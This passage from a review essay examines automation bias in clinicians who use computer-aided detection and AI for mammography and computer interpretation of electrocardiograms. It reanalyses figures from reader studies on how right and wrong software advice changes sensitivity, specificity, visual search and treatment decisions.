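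A proper replication would use new readers and new mammograms, fix the dividing lines in advance, and measure each reader's ability in a separate session. Without one, the idea that the aid gives most readers a small average gain and a few a larger loss is a plausible hypothesis from one dataset.

### What readers did with each feature

Readers in the Taylor trial had used forms to record the features that worried them and score each one from 1 to 5. For *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) entered 2,889 of these forms into a database, covering 59 of the 60 cancers. They set aside 14 cancers that every reader had recalled in both sessions. In the other 45 cases, an expert radiologist identified 82 features of cancer. CAD had correctly prompted 48 of these, prompted one as the wrong type of abnormality and missed 33.

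| Change when readers used CAD, in percentage points | Reader marked the feature | Reader rated it 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer features that CAD prompted correctly | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Cancer features that CAD did not prompt correctly | −4.7 | −3.7 |
| All cancer features | −1.0 | −0.4 |

The changes in the first two rows were significant, and those in the last row were not. If 100 readers examined all 82 features, CAD would lead to about 97 more correct ratings of 3 or higher among the 48 features it prompted correctly, and about 126 fewer among the remaining 34. These changes largely cancel, leaving a net loss of about 30 out of 8,200 judgements, too small to notice in an average.

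This is better evidence than the 2004 experiment that a missing prompt matters, because the same readers judged the same features in both conditions, and their judgements moved in opposite directions depending on what CAD had marked. Readers who had just become stricter would have rated the prompted features lower too. But the effect was much smaller than in 2004, at about four or five percentage points instead of 25.

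Readers were less likely to mark an unprompted cancer feature at all. They may have stopped searching too soon, or they may have noticed the feature but left it off the form because it had no prompt. The forms don't show which happened, because the prompts were already printed on them when readers filled them in.

When CAD falsely prompted an area without cancer, readers who could see the prompt were 12.3 percentage points more likely to mark the area and 4.9 points more likely to score it 3 or higher. For prompts on real cancers, both increases were 2.8 points. Some of this difference is expected, because readers had already noticed many of the cancers without help, and a prompt that makes them examine more features also gives them more chances to misjudge one. All the forms came from women with cancer, so the analysis does not show how many healthy women readers would recall because of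 such prompts.

Alberdi and colleagues call these results preliminary. A single expert decided where the cancers were, and the readers had no experience of CAD before the trial. A reader who uses CAD every day might learn to make better use of its prompts or come to rely on it more.

### The same pattern in a sample from US screening

Stephen Taplin and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Group Health, a health system in Seattle. Most earlier studies of CAD had used selected cases in which a cancer was visible. According to Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006), this study was the first to use a random sample of cases from a screened population. From more than 56,000 screening mammograms taken from 1996 to 1998, the researchers drew 114 from women who stayed free of cancer for two years, 114 from women who developed it within one year,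 and 113 from women who developed it in the following year. The sample was heavily enriched, since two-thirds of the women had cancer within two years, but the researchers had not chosen cases to make the software perform well or badly.

Nineteen radiologists read all 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. Overall sensitivity for cancers that appeared within a year was 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it, while specificity rose from 72% to 75%. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that when CAD had marked a visible lesion, radiologists identified 82.7% of the cancers without CAD and 83.1% with it. When CAD had not marked the visible lesion, they identified 37.4% without it and 30.1% with it. The difference between CAD's effects on marked and unmarked lesions was statistically significant, and cancers that developed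 in the second year showed a similar pattern.

The effect of a missing mark is clearer in Taplin's study than in the 2004 experiment. Readers with CAD in the 2004 experiment were less willing to recall women of every kind, whereas Taplin's radiologists did as well as before on marked cancers but missed about a fifth of the unmarked ones they would have found alone. The design also rules out a difference between two groups of readers as the explanation. Taplin concluded cautiously that the radiologists "may have been deferring to CAD", and that the results raised the question of whether it could do harm.

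On these figures, it would be hard for CAD to increase the number of cancers found. It would have to mark about 95% of cancers just for the gain of 0.4 points on marked cancers to offset the loss of 7.3 points on unmarked ones. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the estimate of the gain is imprecise. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of higher specificity, which allowed about 30 more women in every thousand without cancer to avoid further tests. Both the higher specificity and the loss on unmarked cancers probably arose because readers took the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall. Taplin and his co-authors recommended training radiologists on the masses, asymmetries and distorted tissue that CAD tends to miss.

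The loss on unmarked lesions was an average over test readings and does not show what happened to patients. But Lehman and colleagues later found lower sensitivity with CAD in US practice too, among radiologists who read some mammograms with it and some without.

### Experiments in which prompts raised recalls or changed little

CAD sometimes makes readers less strict. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old screening mammograms originally read as negative, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. CAD marked the site of the cancer in only 16 of the 31. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity still rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and their recall rate for women without cancer rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. All 19 recalled more women. Any loss on unmarked cancers was smaller than the gain elsewhere, but much of that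 gain may have come from a greater willingness to recall anyone.

Other radiologists paid the prompts little attention. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD* describes a University of Chicago study in which eight radiologists read 300 cases, gave each a BI-RADS category, looked at the prompts and then graded the case again. They dismissed 70% of the correct prompts. They were twice as likely to reject a correct prompt when the cancer was visible in both views of the breast but CAD had marked it in only one. Apparently, radiologists can treat a missing mark as evidence against cancer even when CAD has marked the cancer in the other view. Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, report that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the prompts, although the software did help them reduce errors.

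The strongest evidence that CAD changes little comes from *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), which tested two newer products on digital mammograms from a large American screening trial. Fourteen radiologists read 300 cases with iCAD's SecondLook, and 15 read a different 300 with a later version of ImageChecker. Half of the cases in each set were cancers. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen case without cancer. The area rose from 0.71 to 0.72 with each product, and neither change was significant.

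Yee (2014), in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*, reports that average sensitivity rose from 49% to 51% with one CAD product and from 51% to 53% with the other, while specificity fell by one or two percentage points. The radiologists left their cancer rating unchanged in about 98% of cases. Eight of the 29 radiologists improved significantly, but they were not the less experienced ones.

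On its own, the CAD software detected about three-quarters of the cancers, and the average radiologist found about half. Even if CAD marked every cancer that the radiologists found, it must also have marked others that they missed or dismissed, amounting to more than a fifth of all the cancers. When prompted, the radiologists picked up very few of these. Either they did not believe the prompts or they had already seen the features and judged them harmless.

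The two experiments measured different things, so these results do not necessarily conflict with Taplin's. Cole's radiologists recorded a judgement on each case without CAD and then looked at the prompts, so the experiment could detect only changes they made after seeing them. Such changes were rare. Any harm from expecting prompts would already have affected the first rating, which the comparison counted as unaided. Taplin's radiologists read the cases with and without CAD in separate sessions, so they did not expect prompts during their unaided readings.

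## Experiments with wrong advice from newer mammography AI

The radiologists in Cole's experiment almost never changed a rating because of marks from older CAD. Researchers have found larger effects when newer AI, which gives scores and categories, is wrong, but some of their experiments cannot separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the cases.

### A simulated AI that suggested BI-RADS categories

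In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category. The screen showed a suggested category and a heat map that they could turn off. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the system was simulated (Sánchez, *Augmentation or erosion?*, 2026). The system's suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The group sizes below come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

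| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no unaided readings, so the table compares different mammograms under different advice. The 60-point fall in the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy could come from right suggestions raising accuracy on some mammograms, wrong suggestions lowering it on others, and the wrongly labelled mammograms being harder to read in the first place.

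Suppose that, working alone, these radiologists would have read 60% of the correctly labelled mammograms correctly and 50% of the wrongly labelled ones. Right suggestions would then have raised their accuracy by about 20 points, and wrong suggestions would have lowered it by about 30. The remaining 10 points of the gap would be there because the wrongly labelled mammograms were harder to read. In this invented example, the radiologists would get about 57% of the 40 mammograms right alone and about 62% with the AI, even though the AI was wrong on three mammograms in ten.

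With a real AI, the difficulty of the mammograms would probably matter a lot, because people and software tend to fail on the same cases. Experimenters can avoid this problem with a simulated AI by choosing where its mistakes fall, but a few hard mammograms among only 12 would still shift the result. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole fall in accuracy, because the inexperienced radiologists would have had to get about 80% of one group of mammograms right without help and only 20% of the other. Sánchez says the experiment has strong internal validity, partly because it compares each radiologist with themselves. That comparison removes differences between radiologists but not between mammograms.

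The percentages also don't translate directly into missed cancers or needless recalls. A radiologist who chose category 2 (benign) for a mammogram in category 1 (negative) would be wrong by this measure, but the woman would get a normal result either way. As Sánchez points out, the AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients. How often radiologists follow wrong advice depends on the set-up. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another reader study with deliberately altered advice, in which radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of the cases where they saw the AI's answer first.

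### Cancers that a commercial AI missed

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 screening cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with commercial AI software from Lunit, which outlined any region that scored 10 or more out of 100. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

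When readers used the AI, their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers it missed fell from 71% to 39%, or from 10 cancers found to five or six. Their median specificity on its 14 false alarms rose from 21% to 39%, or from three women correctly cleared to five or six. Both changes were statistically significant.

Readers given wrong advice recalled fewer women both with and without cancer, so they did worse in the first group and better in the second. The baselines also left more room for change in these directions, since a specificity of 21% could not fall much further.

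Readers in the 2004 experiment with older CAD also recalled fewer women of every kind, and it was unclear whether the missing marks were responsible. Taib's figures give slightly more reason to think that missing marks do reduce recall. With the AI, the odds of recall fell to about a quarter of the unaided odds for cancers the AI missed, and to about two-fifths for its false alarms. These figures are rough because they come from medians over 14 cases each.

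The order of the readings is another problem, because every reader used the AI in the second round. Anything else that made readers less willing to recall women over those six weeks would look like an effect of the AI. They might have decided that they had recalled too many women the first time. Practice or memory of the cases is a less convincing explanation, because either should also have helped readers find the missed cancers. If half of the readers had used the AI first, the researchers could have separated its effect from that of a second reading.

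Some of the false alarms may not have looked like alarms to the readers. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram with three false prompts, on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region without AI but only two did with AI. The researchers counted the case as a false alarm because it had prompts, but the highest score was 35 out of 100, which could reassure a reader who was already worried. In a Swedish study that also used Lunit software, researchers treated a mammogram as suspicious only if it scored 40 or more. If many of the 14 false alarms had similarly low scores, readers improved by following the AI and not by recognising its mistakes.

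Taib and colleagues suggest that developers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false prompts. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, also concludes that radiologists handled false prompts well. But a specificity of 39% means that readers still recalled about six in ten of these healthy women. Extra prompts also slow reading. The median time was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

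Readers who get used to dismissing prompts may also dismiss correct ones, as they did with older CAD. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes cancers found after screening in cases where the AI had recommended recall but readers overruled it at arbitration, the stage that settles disagreements. The AI had marked the right place in around half of these cases.

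The loss of 32 points on missed cancers is nearly twice the 18 points used earlier in the balance formula. With an AI that marks 90% of cancers, readers would need to gain about 3.6 points on the marked cancers to break even. The loss may be smaller in ordinary screening, where many of the cancers that AI misses leave no visible sign, so readers would have missed them anyway. In contrast, readers working alone found most of the cancers that Taib's AI had missed. According to Sánchez, AI-supported reading increased the number of cancers found in a large Swedish trial of live screening, so the gains can exceed the losses.

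Losses may also be larger in practice, because radiologists who use an AI system routinely have had more time to develop trust in it than Taib's readers, who had little experience of working with AI. Hall quotes an editorial on the study by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

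### Where the readers looked

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes for signs of a shortened search. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (periods when the eye rests on one spot) a second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of about one fewer every 30 seconds.

The average fixation was also shorter with the AI when it raised false alarms, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The abstract by Taib and colleagues links this change to false alarms, as does a passage from their paper in *Radiology* that Hall quotes. AuntMinnie attributes it to missed cancers, which appears to be a mistake. The shorter fixations therefore suggest that readers dismissed false prompts quickly, and are not evidence that they looked less carefully at cancers.

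The researchers interpret the lower fixation rate on missed cancers as a sign that readers put less effort into searching and so didn't detect the lesions. They may be right, but the rate is weak evidence. A reader who searches at the usual pace and stops early has a normal fixation rate, and a low rate doesn't show whether the reader's gaze reached the cancer. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark. The drop in the rate also seems too small to explain, on its own, the loss of four or five cancers out of 14.

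Taib and colleagues found changes in gaze only when the AI was wrong, which is puzzling because readers cannot know in advance which advice is wrong. If the absence of a mark makes them search less, it should do so on healthy women's mammograms too. The AI correctly left only six healthy women's mammograms unmarked, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, provides clearer evidence that AI narrows the search. Twelve radiologists from 10 institutions read 150 mammograms with and without AI while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Half of the women had cancer. The area under the curve, the accuracy measure used in Cole's experiment, rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI.

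| Average over the 12 radiologists | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

Only the last two changes in the table were statistically significant. The radiologists took about as long as before, but spent more of that time on the lesion and looked directly at less of the rest of the breast. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low scores reassured the radiologists and high scores made them look more carefully.

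A narrower search is efficient when the AI has marked the right place, but it makes the radiologist less likely to find a cancer that the AI missed. The averages combine these cases, so radiologists could have improved overall while finding fewer of the cancers that the AI missed. Gommers acknowledges that overreliance could lead to missed cancers, but considers wrong advice relatively uncommon because AI can perform as well as radiologists. This argument doesn't address how much harm wrong advice does when it occurs.

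In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers found lesions sooner with marks on the image, but they took longer overall and looked at more of the lungs, so the marks did not narrow their search. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites earlier experiments suggesting that people over-rely on marks more when they see them from the start than when the marks appear after a first decision.

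### Fewer recalls in a set that was half cancers

The Swedish study with the higher threshold, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), tested a complete screening procedure on mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had a cancer diagnosed within two years. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flagged it, it went to a discussion about whether to recall the woman. Three radiologists shared this work, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's scores and prompts on the screen. An earlier study had set the threshold of 40 to match the specificity of the average radiologist in ordinary screening.

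| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, 2010 to 2013 | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With the AI, the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity moved closer to the AI's. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also correctly cleared 71 more healthy women. They detected 15 fewer invasive cancers measuring up to 15 millimetres across and six fewer larger ones.

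Even so, the radiologists became better at telling women with cancer from women without it. The figures in the table give them scores of about 1.3 without the AI and 1.8 with it on the scale that Meyer and Kuchar use, where 0 is guessing. The AI alone scored about 2.2. The radiologists lost sensitivity because they became much stricter about calling a case positive.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often readers recall healthy women to begin with. Among 1,000 screened women, five of them with cancer, the same changes in rates would spare about 190 healthy women a recall and miss 0.3 more cancers. But no screening programme could operate with a specificity of 67%. If radiologists who already pass 98% of healthy women became more reluctant to recall, they could miss more cancers while sparing few healthy women a recall.

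The radiologists probably became readier to recall as they gradually realised that cancer was common in the set, which is how Al-Bazzaz and colleagues explain their low specificity without AI. This is not the full explanation, because a change in readiness to recall should leave the score on Meyer and Kuchar's scale about the same, and the study radiologists scored only 1.3 without AI, whereas the original screening radiologists scored about 2.3. The original radiologists were different people, and they could see each woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported. The study radiologists also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which makes it harder to recognise a harmless feature that has been there for years.

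When the radiologists read with AI in the second session, they withdrew 168 of their earlier flags and added only six. Ordinary inconsistency would have produced more added flags, although a general shift towards strictness could have contributed alongside the AI. The imbalance also partly reflects where the radiologists and the AI disagreed. Without AI, the radiologists had flagged 59% of the women, while the AI flagged 36%, so most disagreements were about women whom only the radiologists had flagged.

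Of the 168 withdrawals, 111 were correct and 57 concerned women with cancer. In 161 of the 168, the radiologists had rated the finding 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. They seldom withdrew findings that they had rated 4 or 5. This is roughly how a reader should use a negative result from the AI.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues write that wrong withdrawals were more common for subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, than for specks of calcium. But their detailed figures show that radiologists in the first reader's position deferred to the AI much more often over distortion, yet wrongly gave up about the same number of cancers with each sign. They withdrew 29 of 100 flags that involved distortion and eight of 100 that involved calcium. Six of the 29 women had cancer, as did five of the eight.

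The AI also cut the average time for a double reading from 21 seconds to 13. This is consistent with the radiologists searching less, but they had seen all the mammograms before, and Gommers and colleagues found no such reduction. Two of the three radiologists also co-wrote the paper, so they knew what the study was testing.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish a shift towards the AI's balance of sensitivity and specificity, which can be useful, from overreliance that increases mistakes of any kind. Their results mostly fit the first description, but *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* may contain an example of the second. Its AI was about as sensitive as the radiologists who read first, but less specific. The second reader's final decisions had a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 83.6% when a radiologist had read first, compared with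 85.2% and 79.5% when the AI had.

### Whether experience protects readers

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 45.5% of the mammograms for which the AI suggested a wrong one, more than twice the share among the inexperienced. The very experienced might also have done better than the inexperienced on those mammograms without any advice, so the difference could reflect greater skill instead of greater resistance to the AI. But all three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. If the inexperienced radiologists were less accurate on their own, right suggestions must have helped them more, which implies that they relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

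Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, an error that can lead to needless tests. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, they were also less confident in their own ratings, and this may have made them more likely to defer to the AI.

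*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, supports this finding and does include readings made without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. The three groups performed almost equally well without AI, so unaided skill cannot explain why it affected them so differently. However, each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

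Experience may protect readers less against a missing mark than against a false one. When the AI missed cancers that Taib's readers could find alone, the readers missed almost half of them too, despite a median of 14 years' experience. The study had no less experienced group, so it cannot show whether novices would have missed more. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study cannot settle the question either, because the paper describes the second reader as more experienced than the others in one place and less experienced in another. With older CAD, the largest apparent losses were among the most discriminating readers. An experienced reader can examine a marked feature and reject it if it is harmless, but when a cancer is unmarked, their skill helps only if they search the rest of the image as thoroughly as they would have done alone.

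## Experiments with wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms

Several of the mammography experiments do not show how many of the readers' mistakes would have happened without the computer. This is easier to measure with electrocardiograms because the machine prints a specific diagnosis, so researchers can compare how often clinicians make the same wrong diagnosis with and without the printout. *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) reports this comparison for doctors in training.

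### How often residents repeated the computer's mistakes

Tsai and colleagues asked 30 internal medicine residents, qualified doctors training in adult care, to interpret 23 electrocardiograms. In a crossover design, each resident read in one period with the computer interpretation and in another without it. The researchers matched the residents in pairs and chose at random who would start with the computer's help. Cardiologists had decided which findings each tracing contained. The internists who marked the answers did not know which residents had seen the computer's output.

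| | Without the computer interpretation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All findings: residents correct | 48.9% | 55.4% |
| Findings where the computer was right: residents correct | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Findings where the computer was wrong: residents correct | 56.7% | 48.3% |
| Wrong computer readings: residents agreed | 34.6% | 67.7% |

Every change in the table is statistically significant except the fall in accuracy where the computer was wrong (p = 0.131). Without help, the residents did better in both the second and third rows than in the first, so some findings must be in neither of those two rows, perhaps because the computer's output did not mention them.

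Overall accuracy rose because the gain of 15 points where the computer was right outweighed the loss of 8.4 points where it was wrong. By the balance formula used earlier for mammography, the computer would need to be right only about 36% of the time for a gain and loss of this size to improve average accuracy. If it were right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise by nearly 13 points, after subtracting less than one point for its wrong readings. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would see a clear improvement, even though its doctors were making more mistakes than before on the tracings the computer misread.

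The last row of the table is the best evidence of automation bias. Residents agreed with a wrong computer reading about two-thirds of the time when they saw it, but made the same mistake about a third of the time when they didn't. Seeing the wrong reading therefore accounts for only about half of the agreement.

Doctors can often make the same mistake as a computer without seeing its advice, and this is not limited to electrocardiograms. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a similar comparison for other diagnoses. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. When the AI ran in the background and its wrong suggestion was hidden, physicians still gave the same diagnosis in 19 of 47. The difference was not statistically significant.

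Tsai's residents agreed with wrong readings much more often, although their accuracy fell by only 8.4 points. With the computer's help, the share of findings they got right and the share of wrong readings they accepted add up to 116%, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of answers. Presumably the first is the share of the cardiologists' findings that the residents reported, and the second is the share of the computer's false statements that they repeated. A resident who correctly reported an old heart attack but also copied a false statement about the rhythm would then raise both figures. If so, the accuracy score understates the effect of wrong advice, because a reading can get full marks even if it includes a disease the patient does not have.

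### A false statement that changed the treatment

Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, tested whether a wrong computer interpretation affects doctors' clinical decisions as well as their readings of electrocardiograms. At teaching conferences, 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine heard a short case history, interpreted one electrocardiogram and chose how to manage the patient. Each resident took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts included a computer interpretation that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the others had no computer interpretation.

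The two groups did not differ significantly in how they read the tracing (p = 0.62). Yet 30% of the residents given the false statement recommended revascularisation, a procedure to reopen or bypass blocked arteries, compared with 10% of those not given it. The difference remained among residents who read the tracing as showing ischaemia (54% compared with 25%).

Wrong computer advice can change a doctor's decision to treat without changing the written reading, because the decision depends on how sure the doctor is and the reading records only a category. Suppose a resident thinks ischaemia is 60% likely and writes "ischaemia". If the computer wrongly agrees, the resident may raise that estimate to 80% and still write the same word, but 80% may be enough to justify an invasive procedure when 60% was not. Scoring only the readings would make the computer's error appear harmless.

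If so, the residents probably showed the correlation neglect described earlier, giving the computer's agreement too much weight even though they and the program had judged the same tracing. Alternatively, the residents may have been no surer of the diagnosis but thought it harder to justify ignoring a printed warning. That motive would probably be stronger on a ward, where the printout goes into the patient's record, than at a teaching conference.

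The finding that readings did not change is less certain than the finding about treatment. If the groups were about equal in size, the comparison could easily have missed a shift of 10 or 15 percentage points in the share of residents who saw ischaemia on the electrocardiogram. The comparison among those who did see ischaemia is also fragile, because its p-value is 0.048 and the false statement could have affected which residents were in that subgroup.

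A larger problem is that all 105 residents judged the same tracing. More residents would give a more precise estimate for that tracing, but would not show whether it was typical. A tracing that looked nothing like ischaemia might have led nobody to recommend a procedure, and one that looked more like ischaemia might have misled most of the residents with or without the computer. The experiment also included no correct computer statements, so it cannot show how much these might have helped the residents. Nor did it test whether a false "normal" would have made them treat too little.

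### When half of the proposals are wrong

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation of the 12-lead Electrocardiogram* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with many more tracings. Thirty junior doctors at a Czech university hospital each read the same 100 electrocardiograms three times. Fifteen were training in cardiology and 15 in other specialties such as gastroenterology. In one phase, they had no computer diagnosis. In another, they saw a single proposed diagnosis and could confirm it or write their own. The researchers had deliberately made the proposal wrong for half of the tracings. Half of the doctors began with the first of these phases and half with the second. In the last phase, the doctors chose from four proposals, one of which was always correct. Novotny and colleagues think this format could itself reduce bias.

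Both groups accepted nearly nine in ten of the correct single proposals. The cardiology trainees accepted 30.7% of the wrong ones and the other trainees 42.3%. With so few doctors, this difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

These rates look much lower than the 67.7% in Tsai's experiment. The difference may come more from the kind of mistake than from the doctors. Tsai's residents would have made about a third of the computer's mistakes without seeing them, whereas few doctors may reach a wrong diagnosis invented by an experimenter on their own. If hardly any of the Czech trainees would have done so, the proposals caused most of the 30.7% and 42.3%, an effect close to the 33 percentage points that seeing the computer's mistake added in Tsai's experiment. This is a guess, because Novotny and colleagues did not report how often the trainees gave these wrong diagnoses without the proposals.

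Their regression analysis adjusted for specialty, months of experience and confidence. Compared with a wrong proposal, the odds of a correct reading were 1.4 times as high with no proposal and 10.9 times as high with a correct one. A doctor who is right half of the time unaided would therefore be right about 89% of the time with a correct proposal and about 42% with a wrong one. The loss of 8 percentage points from a wrong proposal is almost the same as in Tsai's experiment, but the gain of 39 points from a correct one is far larger.

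Part of that gain probably comes from how the doctors answered. With a correct proposal, they only had to confirm it, whereas without a proposal they had to write the whole diagnosis, and the two cardiologists who graded the answers marked any that left out minor details as only "almost correct". Real software also offers less help than this experiment's correct proposals did, because its diagnoses can be incomplete.

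In a later analysis of the same 9,000 readings, accuracy fell by 43% among the cardiology trainees and 59% among the others when the proposal was wrong. These falls are too large to fit the regression if they are measured from unaided reading, but they fit if measured from reading with a correct proposal. In that case they combine the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice, as does the 60-point gap in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment.

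### Doctors who were wrong were often still confident

Wrong advice would matter less if the doctors who accepted it had doubts, because they might then ask a colleague. Novotny and colleagues had the trainees rate their confidence in every reading on a scale from 1 to 10. They correlated these ratings with the quality of the readings, using a measure that is 0 when there is no link and 1 when ranking the readings by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by quality.

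| Correlation between confidence and quality of reading | Cardiology trainees | Other trainees |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Correct proposal | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wrong proposal | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Four proposals | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The link was weak, and even weaker for both groups when the proposal was wrong. Cardiology trainees were also more confident than the others when their readings were "dangerously incorrect", meaning that the mistake could lead to serious harm. In one of the paper's examples, a tracing shows both a heart attack and a fault in the heart's electrical system, but the doctor reports only the fault.

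The later analysis tested whether a computer model could use the doctors' confidence, age, experience and specialty to identify wrong readings. The best model classified 64.7% of readings correctly, less than 7 percentage points better than always choosing the more common outcome. A hospital that rechecked only the tracings its junior doctors felt unsure about would therefore miss many of their errors.

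Wrong proposals also lowered the confidence of doctors who rejected them. Cardiology trainees who gave the right diagnosis rated their confidence at 8.4 on average when the computer's diagnosis matched theirs and 7.8 when it did not. The drop was about 0.4 points among the other trainees. These drops are small, but the residents in Southern and Arnsten's experiment chose different treatments without changing their readings, so a doctor who correctly rejects the computer's diagnosis might still hesitate to act on their own. Novotny and colleagues did not test this, because they asked only for diagnoses and gave no patient history.

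### Paramedics and heart attacks

Paramedics must act within minutes when they recognize STEMI, a type of heart attack in which part of the tracing, the ST segment, rises because an artery is blocked. Several harmless or less urgent conditions produce a similar pattern. In *The recognition of STEMI by paramedics and the Effect of Computer inTerpretation*, Pilbery, Teare and colleagues tested paramedics online with 12 tracings each, drawn at random from a set of 48. Half of the tracings showed STEMI and the rest showed conditions that mimic it. Half of the computer messages were wrong.

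A wrong computer message multiplied the odds of a correct reading by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81). A correct message multiplied them by 1.80, but the confidence interval ran from 0.84 to 4.91, so the benefit is uncertain. By these ratios, a paramedic who would read 70% of tracings correctly alone would read about 58% correctly with a wrong message and 81% with a correct one. The apparent gain and loss are nearly equal, so a program would have to be right more than half of the time to improve accuracy overall, compared with about a third of the time in Tsai's experiment.

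The figures combine false alarms, which can send a patient for an unnecessary procedure, with missed heart attacks, which can delay a necessary one. This was also a pilot study, and only 150 of the 205 paramedics who completed the first phase completed the second. The effect in the whole group may have been different if those who dropped out were less careful or less skilled.

Differences between paramedics explained only about 6% of the variation in who gave the right answer when the computer's message was wrong, compared with about 33% when it was correct. The results therefore gave little sign of a group of paramedics who could reliably recognize the computer's mistakes.

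### Whether cardiologists are better protected

The experiments that included the most wrong advice have tested trainees and paramedics. Cardiologists have more skill to rely on when the advice is wrong. In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997) observed 22 cardiologists as they each read 80 electrocardiograms. The tracings formed 40 pairs with similar clinical features, and only one tracing in each pair came with a computer interpretation. This let the researchers compare the two conditions without asking anyone to read the same tracing twice.

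With the computer's help, the cardiologists took 28% less time on average and came closer to an expert standard, and their rate of false positives did not rise. That last result is some evidence that they did not simply accept the computer's false diagnoses. But the rate is an average over all the tracings, so if the program seldom made false diagnoses, a few more errors on those tracings would hardly have changed it.

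In *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation by accident and emergency senior house officers?*, Goodacre, Webster and Morris (2001) had ten British junior emergency doctors read 50 tracings each, 25 with a computer report and 25 without. The doctors made major errors in 18.4% of readings with the report and 22.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Little can be learned from this experiment about how doctors respond to wrong advice, because the program had a realistic error rate and made major errors on only two of the 50 tracings. Each doctor saw half of the reports, so there were only about ten readings in which a doctor could have followed a seriously wrong report.

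The same figures show that these doctors often failed to use good advice. If they had copied every report, they would have made major errors about 4% of the time. For them, at least, ignoring correct reports caused more errors than accepting wrong ones. They either did not trust the program or did not understand what it had found.

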